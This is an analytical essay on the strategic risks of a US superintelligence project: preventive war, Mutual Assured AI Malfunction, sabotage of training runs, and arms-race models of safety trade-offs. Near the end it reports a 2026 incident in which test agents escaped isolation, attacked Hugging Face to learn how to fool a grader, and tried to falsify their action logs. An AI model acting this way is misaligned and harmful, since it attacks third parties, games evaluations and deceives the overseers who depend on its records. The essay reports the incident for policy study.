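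The obvious response is to disperse weapons and move them more often. This makes them harder to destroy, but trucks carrying nuclear missiles at higher speeds will have more accidents. A state that fears its communications are vulnerable might use them less, or let lower-ranking officers launch without orders from the capital. Both steps help ensure retaliation but make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

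Some states may automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. North Korea stated in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to the Modern War Institute. Such a policy would discourage an attack on the leadership but leave less chance to correct a false alarm, including one caused by faulty AI.

A frightened state could also launch on warning, firing its missiles before the incoming ones land, or strike first in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the danger to be worse if states automate their own decisions while AI is tracking their weapons. A conventional war could set off the same fears. According to the Nautilus Institute's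 *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, several nuclear-armed states now demand more of their command systems, so it might take less damage to those systems to push them to escalate.

Fearon thinks a nuclear war is more likely to start from such mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned first strike, and he recommends making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Press recommends a mix of silos, submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles, partly because a government that trusts its forces to survive can wait when a warning is ambiguous. The United States therefore benefits if China's leaders are confident that they could retaliate, and a project that aimed at a strategic monopoly would undermine that confidence long before it could disarm them.

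## Would rivals attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded?

Rivals would almost certainly spy on the project and would probably try to sabotage it. An open attack on American data centres is unlikely while the United States can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it would become more likely if a rival's leaders believed that the project was about to make American dominance permanent. They would have much more reason to believe this of a project to build superintelligence than of one to build battlefield AI.

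### Why waiting can be worse than war

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argued that because war is costly, two states that know roughly how a war would end should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. He gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail to reach one: states have an incentive to bluff about their strength, and they may not trust each other to keep to a settlement later.

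Robert Powell developed the problem of trust in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites him for the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. A rising state can offer generous terms today but can't bind itself to honour them once it is strong enough to take everything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China both want a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a disputed region. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so holding it forever is worth 10. China would win a war now with probability 0.5, and war would bring it losses equal to one year's prize. War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to China, and the same to the United States if its losses are equal. Together they would get 8 from fighting, out of a possible 10, so both could gain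 from a deal.

Suppose that the project will succeed next year and cut China's chance of winning to 0.1. A war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to China, so the United States would no longer need to offer it anything. Even if the United States concedes all of this year's prize, waiting is worth only 1 to China, so China attacks. A promise to give China a third of the prize in every later year would be just enough to prevent the war. Keeping that promise would be better for the United States than fighting now, but China has no reason to believe that the United States would keep it.

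| Case | War now | Waiting | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is certain to succeed | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| The project has a one-in-ten chance of success | 4 | 4.24 | Wait |
| Success cuts China's chance of victory only to 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| War would cost China five years' prize | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| China trusts a promise of half the prize for ever | 4 | 5.5 | Wait |

If the project might fail, and failure would leave China as strong as before, China waits rather than attacks as long as it thinks the project has less than about a one-in-six chance of success. It also waits if its losses from war would equal or exceed the value of the prize over four years, as they surely would in a nuclear war.

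The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If China's chance of victory fell from 50% to 10% over eight years, or five percentage points a year, the United States could concede enough each year to make waiting better for China than attacking. Battlefield AI will probably shift the balance gradually, as armed forces buy equipment and train people to use it. The intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expects could shift it too quickly for concessions to keep up.

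### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. They accept the assumptions of those who support a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might rationally risk war to stop it.

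Katzke and Futerman think the attacker would try to keep such a war limited. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. They cite a war game about the race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This is weak evidence, because the players did not face the real consequences of war.

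They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might keep its progress secret, which would be hard for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- Its rivals might think they could still win the race, but then the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to give it time for safety work.

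Better security would make theft less likely but an attack somewhat more likely. If Chinese spies can copy the project's work, China can keep up and the project has failed to gain exclusive control. If the guarded sites and isolated computers that Aschenbrenner wants keep the spies out, China loses its easiest way of staying safe and has more reason to use force. Gathering the work in a few secure places would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit.

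The argument works against anyone who is certain that superintelligence will bring dominance, but it is weaker against people who think it only possible, because a government needs much less confidence to join a race than to start a war. In the example, China would not attack if it gave the project a one-in-ten chance of success, but that chance of a rival dominating the world could still justify spending a great deal on research. Both countries might therefore race for years without either believing in superintelligence strongly enough to attack.

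A war that China hoped to keep limited might also escalate. If China would lose the equivalent of one year's prize from a limited strike and 50 years' prize from a nuclear war, a 6 percent chance of escalation would raise its expected loss to about four years' prize, enough to make it wait. Chinese leaders who planned to bomb data centres in Texas would need to be very sure that the American president would not respond with nuclear weapons.

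Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Their table of payoffs for the trust dilemma gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. It gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, and 0 to the rival, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and leave no dilemma. The 2 and the 0 have evidently been swapped.

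With the numbers corrected, each side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspection of an agreement would not have to be perfect. But the threshold depends on how bad it would be to win the race alone. If the payoff for winning alone were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to see at least a 50 percent chance that the other would hold back. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

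Katzke and Futerman set the winner's payoff low because they think a winner might have to fight a war, or might lose control of its AI or its democracy. But they also describe a case in which a rational government would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, an outcome they consider equally bad. Building it is then the smaller risk. In a mathematical model, RAND researchers similarly treat the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the benefits a state expects from being first and the dangers it perceives. Whether the two countries are in a trust dilemma depends on what their leaders believe about those dangers, and the leaders may disagree.

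### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

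A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's project could escalate in stages. It would begin with espionage, to find out how far the rival had got. It would then turn to covert sabotage, for example by using hackers or insiders to quietly spoil a training run. After that, it would launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, followed by physical strikes on the data centres. As the most extreme step, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

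Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement stabilising because it makes a race less rewarding. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to gamble on a sudden breakthrough, and its rival doesn't have to start a war to protect itself. The lower rungs also give both sides a chance to show they are serious and to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections to reduce guesswork.

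A state that wants exclusive control would protect its data centres against attack and hide its progress. MAIM requires nearly the opposite, because the state must leave its data centres vulnerable and its progress visible to rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think rivals would easily notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer MAIM's main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. In both, one state acts to stop another from getting a weapon instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. The campaign shows that governments sometimes use force this way. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the project would belong to one of the two best-armed nuclear powers. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing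 a new weapon, although the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969.

### Can a rival see what it is meant to stop?

In one of the earliest replies to MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried that a state with poor intelligence might attack a project that was not close to success. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). MAIM depends on each government being able to follow the other's progress, and he thinks this is harder than its supporters admit.

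In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progresses in small steps, so a state can keep advancing without ever doing anything that clearly justifies a strike. Even a rival that could see every data centre might not be able to tell how dangerous the models inside were.

Hendrycks suggests a red line to deal with this. A state would cross it by starting an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis objects to this line in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. The line is also blurred, because each new model already speeds up its makers'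 research a little more than the last one did.

The agents at the leading companies make that objection stronger now than it was in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A Chinese analyst would struggle to decide what percentage should count as an act of aggression.

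Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This example is weaker support than it seems, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, and only the amount of damage that would bring a nuclear response is unclear. With AI research, the two sides might not even agree that anything had happened.

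Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't make a believable threat to respond to what it can't see, and it needs inspections to see what its rival is doing. Abecassis thinks the state would first have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, which starts to look like blackmail.

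His own solution is to move the red line to something visible, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites and inspectors could monitor both. But nearly all advanced AI would then cross the line, including the commercial models that a billion people use, so the Chinese government would in effect have to threaten companies such as Amazon over their plans to build data centres.

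### Would sabotage stop it?

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Abecassis points out that developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware tend to damage only some of their targets. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis knows of, the United States and China often covertly sabotage each other's projects, and both keep making progress, but more slowly.

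Dispersed computing would make attacks even harder. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, and that they could put data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest sites are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would divert time and money from research. They add that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Their reply seems right for at least the next few years.

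ChinaTalk reported a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power. At that ratio, a strike would have to destroy roughly 94 percent of the leading American labs' capacity just to reduce them to the Chinese level. Epoch AI has found that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. If that continues, losing half the project's chips would set it back by about five months, and losing 90 percent by about 17. These delays assume that growth resumes at once, which is unlikely in the middle of a war, and the estimates ignore the loss of staff and stored data.

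Rehman and colleagues argue that the more basic weakness is that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project anyway, so it may as well carry on, since the project might survive. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion, because a delay is a small penalty for a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten much wider damage, which would return the two countries to the ordinary danger of war.

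Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid the riskiest methods because those would be most likely to provoke an attack. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival down and make it more careful, which is a more modest goal than deterrence.

A state threatened with sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took that seriously, they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, while protecting the centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously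 riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing. Poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and hasty attacks would be dangerous whether or not the situation was called MAIM. They also accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. The flaws in MAIM give supporters of the project little reassurance, because they are mostly reasons to expect that rivals would attempt sabotage and that the threat of it wouldn't keep the peace.

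Covert sabotage seems much more likely than a missile attack. It is cheap, the attacker can deny it, and intelligence services already employ people to prepare it. The target government might not even learn that an enemy caused a training run to fail.

### Why open attack is unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined what would push a state towards a preventive attack in each of three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

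The low estimate makes sense because a government would have to believe several things at once: that AI will transform the balance of power, that its rival will get there first, that little time is left, that an attack would work, and that the war would stay small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about a 70 percent chance to the first step in the argument for MAIM, that China would see American superintelligence as a threat of domination. China would still have to decide to act on that fear. If each of the five beliefs had an independent 70 percent chance of being held, a government would hold all five about 17 percent of the time. But the beliefs are not independent, since leaders who are frightened of AI may also persuade themselves that an attack would work.

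The earlier example helps to explain why the leader would be more tempted to attack than the state that is falling behind. Suppose the project has succeeded, so the United States would win a war with probability 0.9, but China will catch up next year and make the odds even. War now is worth 8 to the United States, and waiting is worth 4.6 even if China concedes the whole prize this year. The war would have to cost the United States eight years' prize to deter it, twice as much as it took to deter China. A state that already has the new weapon may also expect to fight at lower cost.

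This finding counts against the claim that exclusive control would keep the peace, because the most dangerous moment might come when the United States was about to lose that control. American restraint in the late 1940s is reassuring, but a president with superintelligence might expect a much easier war than Truman's officers did.

Some American analysts are already considering force to stop China from getting AGI first. In September 2026, CNAS published a report that raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The report discussed how to respond if China made a surprise breakthrough, and it was not a US government plan. But Chinese strategists can read it, and they can hardly ignore the chance that Washington would attack China for trying to get AGI first, which many Americans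 want the United States to do.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This suggests that large commercial data centres are hard to protect completely, even in countries under American protection. It was not a preventive attack on AI research, however, because Iran was already fighting the United States and the sites were in third countries.

In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) infers from the RAND research that telling leaders about powerful AI could be dangerous, because the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. He doesn't think this settles whether to tell them, because keeping governments in the dark is also dangerous. The problem is especially serious for the project's supporters. To win money from Congress, they have to say that the project would give the United States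 overwhelming power, and China's leaders hear this too. Katzke and Futerman argue that Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" would give China and Russia good reason to worry.

### Can the United States promise restraint?

In the bargaining example, the United States could prevent the war with a promise that China believed. Patell and Guest ask how it could make such a promise. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made it easy to do so. They claim only that restraint deserves serious consideration alongside other ways to avoid a preventive war, not that it is the best one.

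A government normally makes a promise believable by doing something that would harm its own interests if it were lying. For example, it might make the promise in public so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest explain why powerful AI weakens such signals.

The "power-shift problem" is that a signal of restraint sent today has to remain convincing after the United States has become vastly stronger. A damaged reputation matters much less to a country that can dominate others than to one that needs their cooperation. Financial penalties could also lose their force, because if AI produced enormous economic growth, a sum that looks serious now might be trivial by the time the promise had to be kept. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.

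The "type-shift problem" is that a state's intentions can change after it makes a promise. Theories of signalling usually assume that intentions stay the same, so that once a state has proved itself peaceful, others can rely on it. But voters replace presidents, presidents change their minds, and overwhelming power might itself change what a government wants. Chinese leaders could fully trust the current American president and still worry about the next one. The fate of the Quebec Agreement is a mild example of this problem, even between allies.

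Keeping the work in private hands would not reassure rivals much. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power, although a company had built it. An official Manhattan Project would remove any remaining doubt that the state was behind the work.

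Stronger promises would restrict what the United States is able to do. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees". They also discuss training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, building hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who can take the country to war. Some of their other ideas rely on technology that does not yet exist. All of them would be hard to prove, because China would have to check that a secret American model contained the restriction and that nobody had made a second copy without it.

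These difficulties are greatest when the rival is certain the project will succeed. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would be much less sure. They might doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy them. They might also expect to catch up later, so the promise would need to last only a few years. Modest reassurance could then be enough.

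In the example, if the project is certain to succeed, an American promise to give China half the prize forever will prevent war only if China thinks there is at least a 67 percent chance that the Americans will keep it. If the project has a one-in-three chance of success, China needs to be only 40 percent confident that they will.

Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a war, and they reject the complaint that it would be a gift to America's enemies. They note that during the Cold War, American governments sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. But in June 2026 President Trump promised an enduring advantage over all adversaries, and a Chinese official who had read that would find it hard to believe a promise of restraint from the same government.

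Other RAND researchers have proposed approaches that depend less on trust. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on surviving whatever advanced AI brings. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. The same is true of China, so an American government that wanted to protect the project from attack would have to accept that China should be able to survive the project's success.

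## Would the project cause or speed up an arms race?

The project would probably speed up an arms race in battlefield AI that has already begun. It could also start one in superintelligence, which China does not yet seem to be racing to build. Its effect would depend on what Chinese leaders already believe about American intentions. American officials have been calling the contest a race for some time.

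### Why software makes reassurance hard

Jervis thought that a peaceful state could ease the security dilemma by buying plainly defensive weapons. Software is much harder to recognize as defensive. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, including one 27 years old. A government could use such a list to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, and a foreign government that learned of the list could not tell which was intended.

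Dodge and Hochberg use this overlap between military and civilian AI as an argument against arms control. The overlap could also lead two governments into a race that neither wanted, because each would have to plan for the worst use of everything the other built.

A drone's capabilities are easier to assess than a language model's, but a software update could let the drone choose its own targets without changing anything a satellite can see.

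### Is there already a race?

The strategist Colin Gray suggested in 1971 that an arms race needs adversaries who are quickly building up or improving their weapons, each taking account of what the other is doing. Britain's decision in 1909 to order eight battleships instead of four, because it feared German shipbuilding, fits that description. Most replacement of old equipment is ordinary modernisation, as when an army buys new trucks because the old ones have worn out. A useful test is whether one side would spend much less if the other stopped its buildup.

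The Pentagon describes competition over AI as an arms race. In the January 2026 memorandum to the Department of War, Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race", said that "speed wins", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a speech about the strategy, he described America's adversaries as "running a wartime arms race", according to *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

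The memorandum's content is more ordinary. Its public text names no rival country or foreign programme that the seven projects are meant to respond to. Much of it concerns data catalogues, hiring, computing contracts and software updates, which a large organisation would need even without a military rivalry with China.

Spending is a better guide than language to whether an arms race is under way. The American funding request for drones and the Chinese army's purchases of swarming vehicles are each large or growing fast, and each country's planners study the other. Both countries are also copying what worked in Ukraine, so some of the growth would continue without the rivalry. Still, the competition in battlefield AI fits Gray's description of an arms race well enough to count as one.

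Evidence of a race to superintelligence is harder to find. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which is odd behaviour for a government that thinks it is in a race for dominance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. Bessent had a policy to defend, but if he is right, China is giving up computing power now for independence later. A government that expected the race to end in two years would probably buy every chip it could.

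### What China wants

In his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is just that. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

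Other analysts read Chinese military writing very differently. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania described Chinese strategists who expected AI to make combat too fast for humans to follow, and who saw a chance to overtake the American armed forces instead of slowly catching up. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, roughly four of which were breached.

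The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Kania's strategists wanted faster command systems and unmanned weapons, and the hackers wanted to steal files. Neither shows that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim does not rule out a race in drones and targeting software. People who cite Chinese military writing to justify a Manhattan Project for superintelligence are therefore relying on evidence about a race in command systems and unmanned weapons.

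The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no project exists, because the Soviet Union did not announce its bomb project either. Some of the signs that Rendall and colleagues looked for have started to appear. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of high-performance AI agents for defence, and an American rule from November restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Neither measure comes close to the secrecy of Los Alamos, but both governments now treat some AI as too sensitive to share.

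### What a declared project would add

Rendall and colleagues mainly fear that even if China is not racing now, it might feel forced to if it came to believe the United States was. They think a race would bring three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, by shifting the balance of power or making leaders think it was shifting. Or people might lose control of the AI itself, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

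Supporters can reply that China already has reason to race. Its leaders have heard an American president promise an enduring advantage over all adversaries and a defence secretary talk of an arms race, and four American companies plan to spend up to $740 billion in a year. Dodge and Hochberg would add that China will build whatever it can regardless of what Washington says, so the United States should go "as quickly as possible".

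This reply is strong for battlefield AI, where a formal project would mostly rename and enlarge an effort that China is already answering, but it is weaker for superintelligence. Chinese leaders can now tell themselves that American companies are chasing profits and that American officials exaggerate. They could not easily dismiss a programme run by a general, funded by Congress and openly intended to keep the result from China.

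Secrecy would make their estimates worse, because intelligence services that can't see what a rival is doing tend to worry more about missing a threat than about exaggerating one. Allied fear of a German atomic bomb outlasted the German programme by years. A race also gives each side's armed forces and contractors a reason to exaggerate the other's programme. If China began a crash programme in response, American officials would take it as proof that they had been right to start theirs.

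### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how an AI arms race affects safety. The model assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything, so it fits superintelligence much better than drones.

In the model, each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

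A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, both begin with safety of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so its expected gain is 0.009. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams cut their safety.

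The two teams stop cutting safety precautions when the gain from a further cut equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. Neither team can reach 0.5 if it alone restores its precautions, because that would make the other team more likely to win.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for better-informed teams, which are longer, give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

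| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and in this table, adding teams makes every case more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows where it stands. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take them too. Suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is e = 1. The leader can then set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could win by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success.

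This seems to contradict Kreps, who argued that clearer information about the balance of power would steady relations between the great powers. But the two arguments could both be right, because openness could make war less likely and accidents more likely. The case against openness is also weaker than the model's headline result suggests. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The leading laboratories now know a good deal about their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns of the table. In that comparison, letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes no difference when enmity is high and helps when it is lower. It does harm in some other cases. For example, if skill matters twice as much (µ = 2), two bitter rivals face a 33 percent risk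 when each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent risk when each knows both.

The model also supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. A leader whose known lead is at least as large as the enmity, e, can take every precaution and still win, which is the "healthy lead" he wants. With e = 1, the lead would have to be very large, and a smaller one would allow only some of the precautions. The project would also have to widen the lead by more than it increased the enmity.

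Enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

### The cost of haste

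The clearest recent example of AI systems escaping their developer's control came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research.

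The agents already had the answers to their test. They believed that an automatic marker would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked and how to fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, with some success.

OpenAI did not know about the attack until about a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant, and the company restarted its tests within days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging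 Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found that its own models had broken into real systems during testing.

This is good evidence that the leading laboratories run systems they can't reliably watch, but weaker evidence that competition is to blame. METR did not examine how OpenAI made its decisions, and a company with no rivals could also fail to pass a warning from one team to another. The evidence about competition comes from employees of leading AI companies. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition in July that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for preventing any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

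OpenAI did then slow down, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a laboratory needed a fifth more computing power for all its work, and the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would fall behind by about six weeks.

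Six weeks is a small part of America's average seven-month lead over China, but it is close to the 49 days that typically separate one leading laboratory's major release from the next. On these figures, the United States could take the precautions and keep most of its lead, while a single American company might lose its place to another. Even these precautions may not be enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

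A military programme could itself add to the haste. Hegseth's January memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Some of those requirements are surely pointless, but testing is how an armed force finds out that its software behaves in ways nobody intended.

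### Fewer rivals at home, a more hostile one abroad

If the pressure to cut corners comes largely from other American companies, merging them might help. A single project could decide to pause without losing customers to a competitor, as Aschenbrenner argues. It might also contain its agents better, since a site with no outside connections is hard to leave as well as to enter. (OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no outside connection either.)

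In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging four American companies into one would therefore make the race with China safer only if average enmity stayed below two and a half times its earlier level. Enmity would probably rise a good deal. American companies want to beat one another, but few of their executives would regard a competitor's success as a catastrophe. A project intended to shut China out of the technology would give both governments reason to see the other's victory that way.

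Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the same two arrangements without a formula. They expect an American national project to centralise control over safeguards and reduce the spread of dangerous models, but also to bring an arms race. Under the present light regulation, they expect companies to race one another but other countries to feel less provoked. They rate the risk of war as high with a national project and medium without one, and the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Both researchers work at an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and others would rate the risks differently. But on their reasoning, a national project may only move the race from companies to governments.

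Governments would also be harder to slow down than companies, because nobody can order the United States and China to pause together. A regulator can give that order to four companies, and the employees' petition asks Washington to support an international framework for doing something similar.

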